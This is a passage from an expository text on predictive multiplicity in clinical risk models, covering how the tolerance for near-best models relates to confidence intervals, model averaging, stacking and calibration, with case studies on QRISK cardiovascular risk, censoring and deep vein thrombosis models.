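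2. Pick one patient and a target risk. If the target is below the patient's baseline risk, refit the model with the requirement that this patient's risk be no higher than the target. If it is above, require a risk no lower than the target.
3. Repeat step 2 for targets of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 and 0.99, and for every patient.
4. Discard each refitted model whose average loss exceeds the baseline model's by more than the tolerance.
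5. Report the lowest and highest risk that the remaining models give each patient.

Suppose a patient's baseline risk is 0.35 and the baseline model's loss is 0.471. Refitting the model to force the risk down to 0.2 might raise the loss to 0.478, and forcing it down to 0.1 might raise it to 0.490. With a tolerance of 0.01, only the first refit is accurate enough to keep, so the lower end of the range is between 0.1 and 0.2. Because the loss is convex, each refit finds the best model that meets the risk target. If that model exceeds the tolerance, so does every other logistic regression with the same predictors that meets the target. The reported ranges are somewhat too narrow because the targets are widely spaced.

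Two of the seven datasets are medical. One has 961 patients and 12 predictors of whether a mammogram shows breast cancer, and the baseline model has an AUC of 0.85. The other has 1,537 patients and 36 predictors of obstructive sleep apnea, and the baseline model has an AUC of 0.76. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of patients whose predicted risk differs from the baseline prediction by at least 0.20 in at least one near-best model, and they report it for several tolerances.

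| Tolerance (average log loss) | Mammogram patients | Sleep apnea patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.5% | 78.4% |
| 0.01 | 35.3% | 95.8% |
| 0.02 | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

In the mammogram data, the share of patients with unstable risks rises from about one in ten to all of them as the tolerance grows tenfold. Reporting that 35.3% of patients have unstable risks therefore means little without a reason to choose a tolerance of 0.01.

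These shares also combine the extremes of many different models. At a tolerance of 0.01, no single near-best model that the searches found moved the risk of more than 3.6% of patients by 0.20 in the mammogram data, or more than 1.2% in the apnea data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues stopped each search after 600 seconds, so the true maximum may be higher, but there is a limit. In a logistic regression without a penalty, moving one patient's risk by $d$ adds at least $2d^2$ to the total extra loss across patients. For a change of 0.20 this is 0.08, so a model with an average extra loss of 0.01 can move at most one patient in eight that far. Replacing the baseline model with another near-best model would therefore change most patients' risks by less than 0.20, even in the apnea data, where almost every patient has some near-best model that moves their risk further.

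The result also depends on the performance measure. In the mammogram data, the share was 45.8% among models within 0.005 of the best AUC and 23.2% among models within 0.0002 of the baseline calibration error. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search minimises log loss and finds only some of the models that do well on the other measures. The calibration figure is probably far too low. About 46% of these patients have cancer, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.46 would have almost no calibration error. That model would belong to the full set, and it would change the predicted risk by more than 0.20 for every patient with a baseline risk below 0.26 or above 0.66.

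### Enumeration and sampling

Researchers have to build the set differently for other types of model. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed TreeFarms, the tree-listing algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues built on. With ten yes-or-no predictors, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth at most four, too many to check one by one. The algorithm instead builds trees branch by branch and calculates the best score that any completion of a partial tree could reach. If even that score is outside the tolerance, it discards all the trees that could grow from that partial tree.

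The remaining set can still be enormous. A dataset on criminal reoffending produced 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score. Because the tolerance is a percentage of the best score, 15% allows more extra error on a hard problem than on an easy one. The score counts wrong classifications and adds a penalty for each leaf, so it ignores how close a predicted risk is to 0 or 1. Complete enumeration identifies every tree within a given tolerance but doesn't help choose the tolerance.

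Neural networks have too many possible weights to enumerate. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes a way to sample near-best networks by randomly switching off or perturbing parts of one trained network and keeping the variants whose loss stays within the tolerance. On three medical datasets, this was 29 to 130 times faster per model than retraining and usually found more disagreement. On a mammography dataset, retraining with new seeds gave ranges close to zero, while dropout found clear differences at the same loss. A third method, which pushes the weights towards a different prediction for each patient, found even more disagreement but took thousands of times longer than dropout.

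All three methods underestimate the full range because they only sample the possible models and can miss the most extreme predictions. A narrow range from a few retrained networks may mean that the search was too limited to find those predictions.

### The tolerance that matches a 95% interval

For logistic regression, a short calculation replaces the thousands of refits and shows what a given tolerance means. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted coefficients and $x$ the patient's predictor values, so that the patient's log-odds are $\hat\theta^\top x$. Close to its minimum, the average log loss is approximately

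$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the coefficients move away from their best values. Under this approximation, the candidate set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$.

The change in coefficients that alters this patient's log-odds most for a given loss of fit is in the direction $H^{-1}x$. Write $q = x^\top H^{-1}x$. Moving a distance $t$ in that direction changes the log-odds by $tq$ and raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2q$. Setting the rise in loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $t = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/q}$, so the log-odds range over

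$$\hat\theta^\top x \pm \sqrt{2\varepsilon q}.$$

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) proves the formula for the lower end and uses it to find changes, such as a higher income for a loan applicant, that would reverse a decision under every near-best model. Its $H$ is not divided by the number of people, which would suit a tolerance on the total loss instead of the average loss.

The ellipsoid is only an approximation. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) found that, for a related type of model, an ellipsoid based on the Hessian contained more models from outside the true set than one fitted by optimisation, but fewer than the sets produced by the other methods tested.

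A standard confidence interval uses the same quantity. If the model has the right form and the sample is large, the variance of the patient's log-odds is $q/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients. The 95% interval is then

$$\hat\theta^\top x \pm 1.96\sqrt{q/n}.$$

The two ranges are equal when $2\varepsilon q = 1.96^2 q/n$, which gives $\varepsilon = 1.92/n$. Because $q$ cancels, the same tolerance reproduces every patient's confidence interval. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici give a more general version in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). If the loss is the negative log likelihood, the lowest and highest predictions over a candidate set with this tolerance are the ends of a profile likelihood interval. This is a standard interval that does not require the ellipsoid.

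With a flat prior and a large sample, the middle 95% Bayesian interval is also nearly the same, because the posterior for the coefficients is approximately normal with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}/n$. Other priors matter less as the sample grows. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) adds that this makes a model of the wrong form more troublesome than a poor prior.

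For a patient with log-odds of −2.2 (a risk of 0.10) and $q = 50$, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a half-width of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01 \times 50} = 1$. The log-odds therefore range from −3.2 to −1.2, and the risks from 0.04 to 0.23. This calculation does not use the number of patients.

| Patients | Range with tolerance 0.01 | 95% confidence interval | Tolerance that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 0.0192 |
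| 1,000 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.0002 |

A tolerance of 0.01 is too strict as a measure of estimation uncertainty below 192 patients and too loose above that, because it limits the average loss, while the evidence against a model depends on the total loss. Over 100 patients, an average difference of 0.01 adds up to 1, which chance can easily produce. Over 10,000 patients, it adds up to 100, which is too large to be due to chance.

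The ranges match a 95% interval at a tolerance of 0.0020 for the mammogram data and 0.0012 for the apnea data, so even the smallest tolerance in the earlier table, 0.005, is too large for both. At 0.01, the ranges extend 4.4 standard errors on either side of the baseline log-odds for the mammogram data and 5.5 for the apnea data, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval. Much of the disagreement in those data comes from models that the data provide strong evidence against.

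### Which patients have wide ranges

The definition of $H$ implies that the average of $p(1-p)q$ over the patients used to fit the model equals the number of coefficients, where $p$ is the predicted risk. The apnea model has 37 coefficients, including the intercept, and the mammogram model has 13, so the apnea patients' ranges should be wider at the same tolerance, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues found. For the patient with $q = 50$ and a risk of 0.10, $p(1-p)q$ is 4.5, which is typical of a model with four or five coefficients.

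Patients with unusual combinations of predictor values have a larger $q$, because few others limit the model's predictions for them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that in all seven datasets, fewer than 10% of people who shared their exact predictor values with more than 20 others had ambiguous risks.

The width of the risk range also depends on the baseline risk. A half-width of 1 in log-odds gives a range of 0.27 to 0.73 around a risk of 0.5, but only 0.004 to 0.027 around a risk of 0.01. This is why every mammogram patient with a baseline risk between 0.45 and 0.55 was ambiguous when the tolerance was 0.005 in AUC. It also means that a cut-off of 0.20 ignores most differences between low risks, although these can matter more to treatment. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, for which they suggest a cut-off of 1 percentage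 point. One recommendation they cite is to withhold blood thinners below a risk of 0.3% and prescribe them from 2.9%, so a range of 0.4% to 2.7% covers most of the risks for which the decision is open.

### Other ways to choose the tolerance

Watson-Daniels and colleagues recommend a tolerance that reflects uncertainty about the baseline model's performance, which an analyst could estimate with a bootstrap. Hsu and Calmon suggest using the upper end of a bootstrap confidence interval for the lowest loss, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses overlapping confidence intervals for two models' error rates. These tolerances shrink as the sample grows, but too slowly.

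Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a risk of 0.10. The log loss then has a standard deviation of 0.66 across patients, and with 1,000 patients the upper end of a 95% interval for the average log loss is 0.041 above the estimate. This margin is about 21 times the matching tolerance of 0.0019. A tolerance of 0.041 would give the patient with $q = 50$ a range of 0.01 to 0.46, compared with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.15.

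The uncertainty in a single model's loss is a poor guide to the tolerance, because good models share most of it. A sample with unusually many deaths raises the loss of every good model, and this has no bearing on which of them is better. The tolerance should instead reflect the difference in loss between two models on the same patients, which varies much less. The uncertainty in a single model's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas the appropriate tolerance falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the mismatch gets worse with more data.

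Fisher, Rudin and Dominici derive another tolerance that falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their interval is valid at any sample size, even if the model has the wrong form. If no patient's loss can differ by more than 1 between a model and the reference model, the tolerance for 95% confidence with 1,000 patients is 0.086, about 45 times the matching value. They acknowledge this disadvantage and use their results mainly to justify estimates of the set's range, not as practical intervals.

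The right width for the range also depends on whether it has to hold for one patient or for everyone. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared their range with a 90% Bayesian interval for one person in a small breast cancer dataset. They set the tolerance to the highest loss in the 90% credible region, and the range was much wider than the interval. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tolerance, although they present it as a difference between the two frameworks. A region that contains 90% of the posterior for all the coefficients together has to extend further than an interval for one prediction. With ten coefficients, the highest loss in such a region is about $8.0/n$ above the minimum, while a 90% interval for one patient corresponds to only $1.35/n$. The range on the log-odds scale would then be 2.4 times as wide as the interval, even if both methods used the same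 posterior.

The larger value is correct for a claim about every possible patient at once. At 95% confidence, such a claim requires a tolerance of about 0.012 for the mammogram model and 0.017 for the apnea model, so 0.01 is not too large by that standard. A doctor advising one patient needs only the narrower interval.

A fixed tolerance is easier to defend when the range serves a different purpose. A hospital might accept any model within 0.01 of the best because cost or simplicity matters more than such a small loss of accuracy. The range then shows how much a patient's risk depends on which acceptable model the hospital picks, and it need not shrink with more data. This is multiplicity, which Ganesh and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty.

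When the tolerance is $1.92/n$, a set of logistic regressions with the same predictors just reproduces an interval that any statistical package can calculate. Adding other types of model could bring in model uncertainty, but the derivation of this tolerance compares coefficient values within a single model, so it cannot establish how much worse than a regression a random forest may be and still be included.

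### Weighting the models

Bayesian model averaging avoids a cut-off by weighting each model's prediction by the model's probability given the data. Suppose two models have the same prior probability and similar complexity, but the second model's average log likelihood over $n$ observations is lower by $\Delta$. The second model's weight is then about $e^{-n\Delta}$ times the first's.

If $\Delta = 0.01$, the second model's relative weight is 0.37 with 100 patients and 0.00005 with 1,000. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 admits this model in both cases, and a simple range gives it as much influence as the best model. A model at the edge of the matching tolerance has a relative weight of $e^{-1.92}$, or about 0.15, however many patients there are.

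A cut-off can also remove too much. A thousand models that each have a thousandth of the best model's weight together have as much weight as the best model. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) reports that, in experiments that combine several factors, keeping only near-best models lost some of the uncertainty about which model was right. A correction that started from those models and recovered the rest of the posterior gave almost the same intervals as the full calculation in about 70% less time.

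The usual objection to Bayesian averaging is that its weights are overconfident when every model is wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience in which one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large differences. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example with two models, one that assigns every event a probability of 0.2 and one that assigns 0.8. If the true probability is 0.5, both are equally bad. Yet if 55 of 100 patients have the event, the second model becomes $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as probable as the first. A count at least this far from 50 occurs in more than a third of samples, so an analyst will often be almost certain of one of two equally bad models.

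The objection is strong for clinical prediction, where nobody believes any of the models is exactly true. It also applies to the confidence interval in the earlier table, which can be narrow around a wrong risk, as a bootstrap interval can. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici argue that a wider candidate set is useful in this situation because different near-best models may each describe part of the truth. The set would still need a tolerance, which the data do not determine.

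Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined prediction performs. Yao and colleagues extended it from single predictions to whole predictive distributions in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). For each patient $i$, the analyst fits every model to the other patients and records the probability $p_k(y_i)$ that model $k$ gives to what happened to patient $i$. The weights $w_k$, which are at least zero and add up to 1, are those that maximise

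$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i).$$

With 55 events among 100 patients, stacking gives a weight of 0.58 to the model that predicts 0.8 and 0.42 to the other. The combined risk is 0.55, close to the true 0.5. Bayesian averaging would give almost exactly 0.8. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian averaging, possibly because it relies on cross-validation. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for candidate models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

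Stacking improves the risk estimate but does not give an interval for it. In the same example, the weighted standard deviation of the two models' predictions is 0.30, while the combined risk is wrong by only 0.05. The models disagree because they are wrong in opposite directions, so their errors mostly cancel when combined. The spread of stacked models can therefore greatly exaggerate the uncertainty of the prediction a doctor would use.

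Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, show when averaging helps in linear regressions that add predictors one at a time. The benefit depends mainly on predictors whose contribution is close to the noise level, $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. For a predictor exactly at that level, including it and omitting it add the same amount to the expected error, and including it at half weight adds half as much. Cui and Yang also prove that averaging has a guaranteed minimum benefit when the candidate set is large relative to the best model's error. Disagreement among near-best models is then a reason to combine them. Since a model's true error is unknown, they calculate confidence sets for which models are near-best, an uncertainty that a list based on measured performance does not show.

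### Calibrating the spread on held-out patients

Another option is to adjust the width of the range until it contains a chosen share of outcomes, say 90%, in patients the models have not seen. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes one way to do this for practitioners, as part of a framework called PCS (predictability, computability and stability). To make a PCS interval, the analyst discards models that predict poorly, refits the others on perturbed versions of the data, and stretches or shrinks the range of their predictions until it reaches the chosen coverage. This replaces an arbitrary tolerance with a measurable target, although the analyst still decides which models predict well enough to keep.

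The perturbations can include decisions that a bootstrap does not vary, such as how to clean the data. Rewolinski and Yu describe a class at Berkeley whose students each cleaned the same records of children with head injuries, with guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and inconsistent entries very differently. The performance of models trained on the different cleaned datasets varied about as much as it did when the researchers bootstrapped each student's dataset. This comparison of overall performance does not show how much one child's predicted risk would change, but a tolerance applied to a single cleaned dataset would capture none of the variation due to cleaning.

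Conformal prediction also uses held-out outcomes. The analyst scores how badly the model predicted each held-out patient's outcome and finds a cutoff that, for example, 90% of the scores do not exceed. The prediction for a new patient is the set of all outcomes that would score at or below that cutoff. If the new patient comes from the same population, the set contains the actual outcome at least about 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard this as a separate problem from theirs because it concerns differences between new and past data rather than differences among near-best models.

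Both methods work well for outcomes such as blood pressure or length of stay, where an interval and an outcome are on the same scale. For a yes-or-no event, they have the difficulty Barber describes, because they cover outcomes rather than risks. Among patients with a risk of 0.10, about 90% of outcomes are 0, so a range of 0.04 to 0.23 would have to extend down to 0 to contain 90% of outcomes, however precisely the model had estimated the risk. If a conformal set's score depends only on the predicted risk, two patients with a predicted risk of 0.10 get the same set, even if one estimate is based on thousands of similar patients and the other on only a few.

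## Cardiovascular risk and deep vein thrombosis, where modelling errors widen the spread

General practitioners in England use the QRISK model to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of developing cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attack and stroke. National guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for patients whose risk is 10% or more. QRISK's developers fitted it to the records of millions of patients, so its confidence intervals are very narrow. If similar models still give the same patient very different risks, a small sample cannot be the reason.

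### A falling trend that the model ignored

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt QRISK from the records of 3.86 million patients in England between 1998 and 2015, then added information in stages. Model A had the predictors of QRISK2, the version doctors were then using. Model B added those new to its successor, QRISK3, such as migraine and steroid use. Model C added alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickening of the heart muscle, and large numbers of consultations or prescriptions. Model D added the date the patient entered the study, and model E added the region. Model F used the same equation as model E but filled in missing measurements differently.

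All six models ranked patients about equally well. Harrell's C, a version of the c-statistic for events that happen at different times, was 0.86 to 0.87 for women and 0.84 to 0.85 for men. For test patients with a predicted risk of 9% to 10% under model A, the table shows the middle 95% of the risks that each fuller model predicted.

| Model | What it added | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | QRISK3 predictors | 8.0% to 13.5% | 8.4% to 11.8% |
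| C | Further illnesses and use of care | 7.7% to 16.1% | 8.3% to 13.8% |
| D | Date of entry | 4.9% to 15.0% | 5.5% to 13.2% |
| E | Region | 4.6% to 15.5% | 5.1% to 13.7% |
| F | Different values for missing measurements | 4.4% to 16.3% | 4.6% to 15.8% |

For the same women, the 95% confidence interval under model A averaged 9.1% to 9.9%. The range under model F is about 15 times as wide, but it is a range across women, each of whom has only one risk under model F. The range shows how far a patient's estimated risk might change if her doctor switched from model A to model F, which is not quite the same as the spread of several models' estimates for one patient.

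The movement has more than one kind of cause. The extra predictors in models B and C divide women whom model A treats as alike into smaller groups with higher and lower risks. This part of the movement is the reference class problem again, and it can occur without any model being in error.

Leaving out the date of entry is a modelling error. Among patients with the same predictor values, the rate of new cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, or by half over the 17 years from 1998 to 2015. Model A averages over the whole period, so it underestimates risk for patients who entered early and overestimates it for those who entered late. Adding the date lowered the bottom of the women's range from 7.7% to 4.9%, the largest single change in the table.

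The direction of this error is known for a patient seen today, because the doctor knows the year. Pate and colleagues applied the models to patients registered on 1 January 2016. Of those with a risk of 10% or more under model A, 64% of women and 52% of men fell below 10% under model F. Among the test patients, who had entered at any time since 1998, the figure was only 13% for each sex. If the same pattern held across England, using model F instead of model A would move 3.8 million of 6.7 million people below the threshold for a statin. A doctor shown only a range of 4.4% to 16.3% would not see the direction of the error, and could assume that a present-day patient's predicted risk is as likely to be too low as too high.

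Some performance measures did improve. For women, one measure of explained variation rose from 0.58 under model A to 0.61 under model F. Pate and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the gains, but they calculated most of their measures on 200,000 patients whose data they had not used to fit the models, and overfitting should not improve those results.

Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020) later tested the trend directly in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*. They fitted a model with the QRISK3 predictors to patients who entered before 2010, then used it to predict five-year risks for about 800,000 who entered later. The predicted risks were well calibrated for the earlier patients and substantially too high for the later ones. Including the date of entry in the model removed most of the error and lowered the later patients' average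 predicted risk by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men.

This correction could do harm if disease had fallen because more people took statins, since lowering everyone's predicted risk would then withdraw the drug from the people it was protecting. Pate and colleagues therefore estimated what the risks would have been without statins, by reweighting patients so that starting the drug no longer depended on how their health had changed during follow-up. Including the date still lowered average predicted risk by about a third. They also report that only 1% to 2% of patients started a statin each year, which they consider too few to explain the fall in disease.

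The cause of the decline remains unknown. Changes in how practices record disease could partly explain it, although much of the data on events came from hospitals and death certificates. Pate and colleagues want other researchers to reproduce the result in another database before anyone changes the models in use. A model that includes the date as a predictor assumes that the decline will continue. If every model in a candidate set makes that assumption, the spread of their predictions will not reflect the uncertainty about it.

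Missing measurements add less uncertainty and are easier to fix. Only 38% of the women had a cholesterol ratio on record. When a measurement is missing, the QRISK calculator uses the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and models A to E did the same. Model F used plausible values drawn at random, which vary as real measurements do. This widened the range slightly, from 4.6–15.5% to 4.4–16.3%. A doctor can remove this part of the uncertainty by measuring the cholesterol ratio with a blood test.

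### Patients who leave before ten years

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, kept the predictors fixed and changed the modelling technique. They applied 19 techniques to 3.66 million patients in the same database: 12 families of machine learning model, three Cox models (the standard regression for the time until an event, and the type that QRISK uses), three other survival models and a logistic regression. All used the QRISK3 predictors except the Framingham score, an older Cox model from the United States. The c-statistics were all about 0.87.

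Predicted risks for individual patients differed widely between models. For patients with a QRISK3 risk between 9.5% and 10.5%, one random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, a neural network 2.4% to 7.2% and a logistic regression 2.2% to 5.8%. All three ranges are below the QRISK3 risk. If the models had differed only by chance, about half of the patients would have received higher risks than QRISK3 gave them.

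The main reason is censoring, where follow-up ends, often because a patient moves house or changes doctor, before researchers know whether the event happened within the period of interest. When Li and colleagues removed everyone who was lost before ten years without cardiovascular disease, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained. Survival models use the years each patient was observed, but ordinary classification methods need a yes or a no for every patient, and the machine learning models counted those who had left as a no.

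In a hypothetical example, there are three groups of 10,000 patients, and 2%, 4% and 10% of those still free of disease develop it in each five-year period. Half of the patients who are free of disease after five years then leave. In the middle group, 400 patients develop disease in the first five years and 4,800 of the other 9,600 leave. Of the 4,800 who stay, 192 develop disease in the next five years. The actual ten-year risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8%. An analyst who counts the patients who left as free of disease finds 592 cases among 10,000 patients, or 5.9%, while one who deletes them finds 592 among 5,200, or 11.4%.

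| Group | Actual ten-year risk | Leavers counted as free of disease | Leavers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Middle | 7.8% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| High | 19.0% | 14.5% | 26.4% |

Counting the leavers as healthy lowers every risk by about a quarter, and deleting them raises every risk by about 40% to 50%. At a threshold of 7.5%, the first mistake would leave the middle group untreated. The order of the three groups is the same in every column, so the c-statistic cannot reveal either mistake.

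In real data, younger patients leave follow-up more often, so counting patients who leave as healthy lowers younger patients' predicted risks the most. These younger patients mostly have the lowest risks already, so this tends to widen the gaps between patients' predicted risks more than it changes their order.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), is not much more sensitive. For a patient with an actual risk $p$ and a predicted risk $\hat p$, its expected value is

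$$p(1-p) + (p-\hat p)^2.$$

In the middle group, the first term is 0.0723 whatever the model predicts, and predicting 5.9% instead of 7.8% adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. Li and colleagues found Brier scores of about 0.03 for all their models and took them as a sign of similar calibration. But when they compared predicted risks with observed rates that allowed for censoring, the models that ignored censoring clearly underestimated risk.

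Of 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% (about 129,000) would fall to a lower category under another model. The University of Manchester's press release about the study, *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients*, attributes this figure to machine learning models, but the article's wording, "when using another model", could also include the survival models and the Framingham score. Of the 691,664 patients at or below 7.5% on QRISK3, 13.6% (about 94,000) would rise above it. Ignoring censoring only lowers predicted risks, so it cannot explain these rises.

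Censoring does not explain all of the variation among patients who moved down either. The random forest's risks range from 2.9% to 9.2%, so the highest is about three times the lowest. Multiplying every risk by a constant to correct the general level would not change that ratio. Li and colleagues also found that the same algorithm gave different risks in different software packages, because their available settings differ. Some disagreement would therefore remain after correcting for censoring, although it is unclear how much of it reflects real doubt about the patients.

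QRISK3 is also a questionable standard for comparison. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* notes that QRISK3 treats people who die of other causes as censored, whereas two other recommended models, PREVENT and SCORE2, adjust for these deaths. Censoring treats people who have died like people who have moved house, who can still have a heart attack. If the 4,800 leavers in the middle group had died, the correct ten-year risk would be 5.9%, and 7.8% would be too high. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) reports that recommended tools that ignore competing deaths overpredict cardiovascular disease in older people and those with several illnesses. The falling trend also makes QRISK3's risk estimates too high for recent patients.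 Part of the gap between QRISK3 and the neural network may therefore be QRISK3's error, and the correct risk for many patients probably lies between the two.

Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no software that could apply machine learning with proper treatment of censoring to a dataset of this size. In *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) later trained random forests and neural networks designed for survival data on more than 700,000 records from English general practice, although they sampled the database to keep the computing manageable. Analysts choosing candidate models for ten-year risk now have little justification for including models that treat patients who left the database early as healthy.

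### Five models for suspected thrombosis

Diagnosis involves no censoring, because the outcome is either present or absent on the day, but diagnostic models can still be miscalibrated for other reasons. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) used data on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs. Ultrasound found a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). The study applied five modelling techniques to the same six predictors: age, sex, previous thrombosis, active cancer, a blood test for clotting called D-dimer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.

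The AUCs were 0.84 for ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression and a neural network, 0.82 for a support vector machine and 0.81 for a random forest. Because a missed clot can kill, the treatment threshold was very low, at a risk of 0.02. Yusufujiang and colleagues picked ten patients at random and compared their risks. One of them, patient 195, had these:

| Technique | Risk for patient 195 | Calibration |
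|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.00 | Poor |
| Logistic regression | 0.011 | Good |
| Neural network | 0.012 | Good |
| Ridge regression | 0.028 | Slightly too low at higher risks |
| Support vector machine | 0.10 | Poor |

The two well-calibrated models differ by 0.001 for this patient and lead to the same decision. The extremes of the range, 0.00 and 0.10, come from the two models with clear calibration faults. Taken at face value, that range would leave it unclear whether the patient is almost certainly free of a clot or has a one in ten chance of one. Another patient had a risk of 0.03 under the random forest, 0.36 under logistic regression and 0.37 under the neural network. All three are above the threshold, and the well-calibrated models again nearly agree.

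The faults come from how each model's risks were calculated. The random forest's risk was the share of its 1,000 trees that voted for thrombosis. If every tree puts a patient in a group of whom 10% have a clot, every tree votes no, and the forest's risk is 0 instead of 0.10. A support vector machine fits a boundary between patients with and without a clot and does not produce probabilities, so the software fits a separate regression to convert its scores into risks.

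Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients, which pulls all predicted risks towards the average, here 0.19. This is probably why patient 195's risk was 0.028 rather than 0.011. Ridge regression put all 6,087 patients at or above the threshold. Yusufujiang and colleagues had tuned the techniques to maximise the AUC, which hardly falls when the coefficients are shrunk too much, because the patients stay in much the same order.

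Yusufujiang and colleagues assessed all five models on the patients they had used to build them, which limits what we can conclude from the study about the models that passed. The average risk predicted by an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept always equals the observed rate in its training data, so part of that model's good calibration was guaranteed. A neural network can also look better calibrated on its training data than on new patients.

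The reported classification results also need care. At the threshold of 0.02, the neural network had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.75, so it put 82% of patients with a clot above the threshold and 75% of those without one below it. About 206 patients with a clot and 3,706 without one were therefore below the threshold, which gives a negative predictive value (the share of patients below the threshold who had no clot) of 0.95. This means 5.3% of the group had thrombosis, whereas in a well-calibrated model the share should be less than 2%, or fewer than 79 of these 3,912 patients. The logistic regression results are consistent with the threshold, since about 1.5% of the patients below it had a clot.

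The neural network's good calibration and its classification results therefore cannot both be right at this threshold. The classification results may belong to a higher threshold. Until someone resolves this, the large difference in sensitivity between the neural network and logistic regression (0.82 against 0.98) is not good evidence that well-calibrated models lead to different decisions.

### Why a matching AUC is not enough

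Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, as does applying any other strictly increasing function to every risk. Raising every risk to the power 0.1 turns 0.10 into 0.79, and using the power 3 instead turns it into 0.001. A candidate set defined by AUC alone would contain both models even with a tolerance of zero. With enough such functions, every patient's range of predicted risks runs from almost 0 to almost 1, so its width carries no information about the patient.

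Li and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that predicts a 50% risk for everyone who stays well and a risk between 50.2% and 50.3% for everyone who has the event. The model ranks patients perfectly, but its risk estimates are useless.

Established models can be miscalibrated without anyone transforming them on purpose, because doctors use them on different patients. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* reports QRISK3's performance in 374,917 people who had consulted a doctor about chest pain without a clear cause. The c-statistic was a respectable 0.79, but the predicted risk averaged only about half the observed risk. A well-calibrated model with the same c-statistic would predict about twice as much risk on average, and this difference would be QRISK3's error.

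The usual remedy is recalibration. On new patients, the analyst fits a logistic regression with the old model's log-odds as the only predictor:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

The intercept $a$ corrects risks that are too high or too low overall, and the slope $b$ corrects risks that are too extreme or too close together. A positive $b$ leaves the ranking unchanged. For ten-year outcomes, the analyst needs a version of this correction that allows for censoring. If models agree after this step, their earlier disagreement was only about the scale of risk and did not reflect uncertainty about the patient.

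Recalibration can miss errors because it checks patients only in groups with similar predicted risks. Pate and colleagues' model B ignored the fall in risk over time, yet when they divided the women into tenths by predicted risk, its average prediction was within 0.5 percentage points of the observed risk in every tenth. Each tenth contained early patients whose predicted risks were too low and late patients whose predicted risks were too high, and the errors cancelled. They appear only when someone sorts the patients by date. Patients can be sorted in many other ways, so an analyst needs some way to choose which groups to check.

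### Letting the models show where to look

Roth and colleagues propose checking the patients on whom two models disagree. They argue from a short calculation that wide disagreement between two models can be used to correct one of them.

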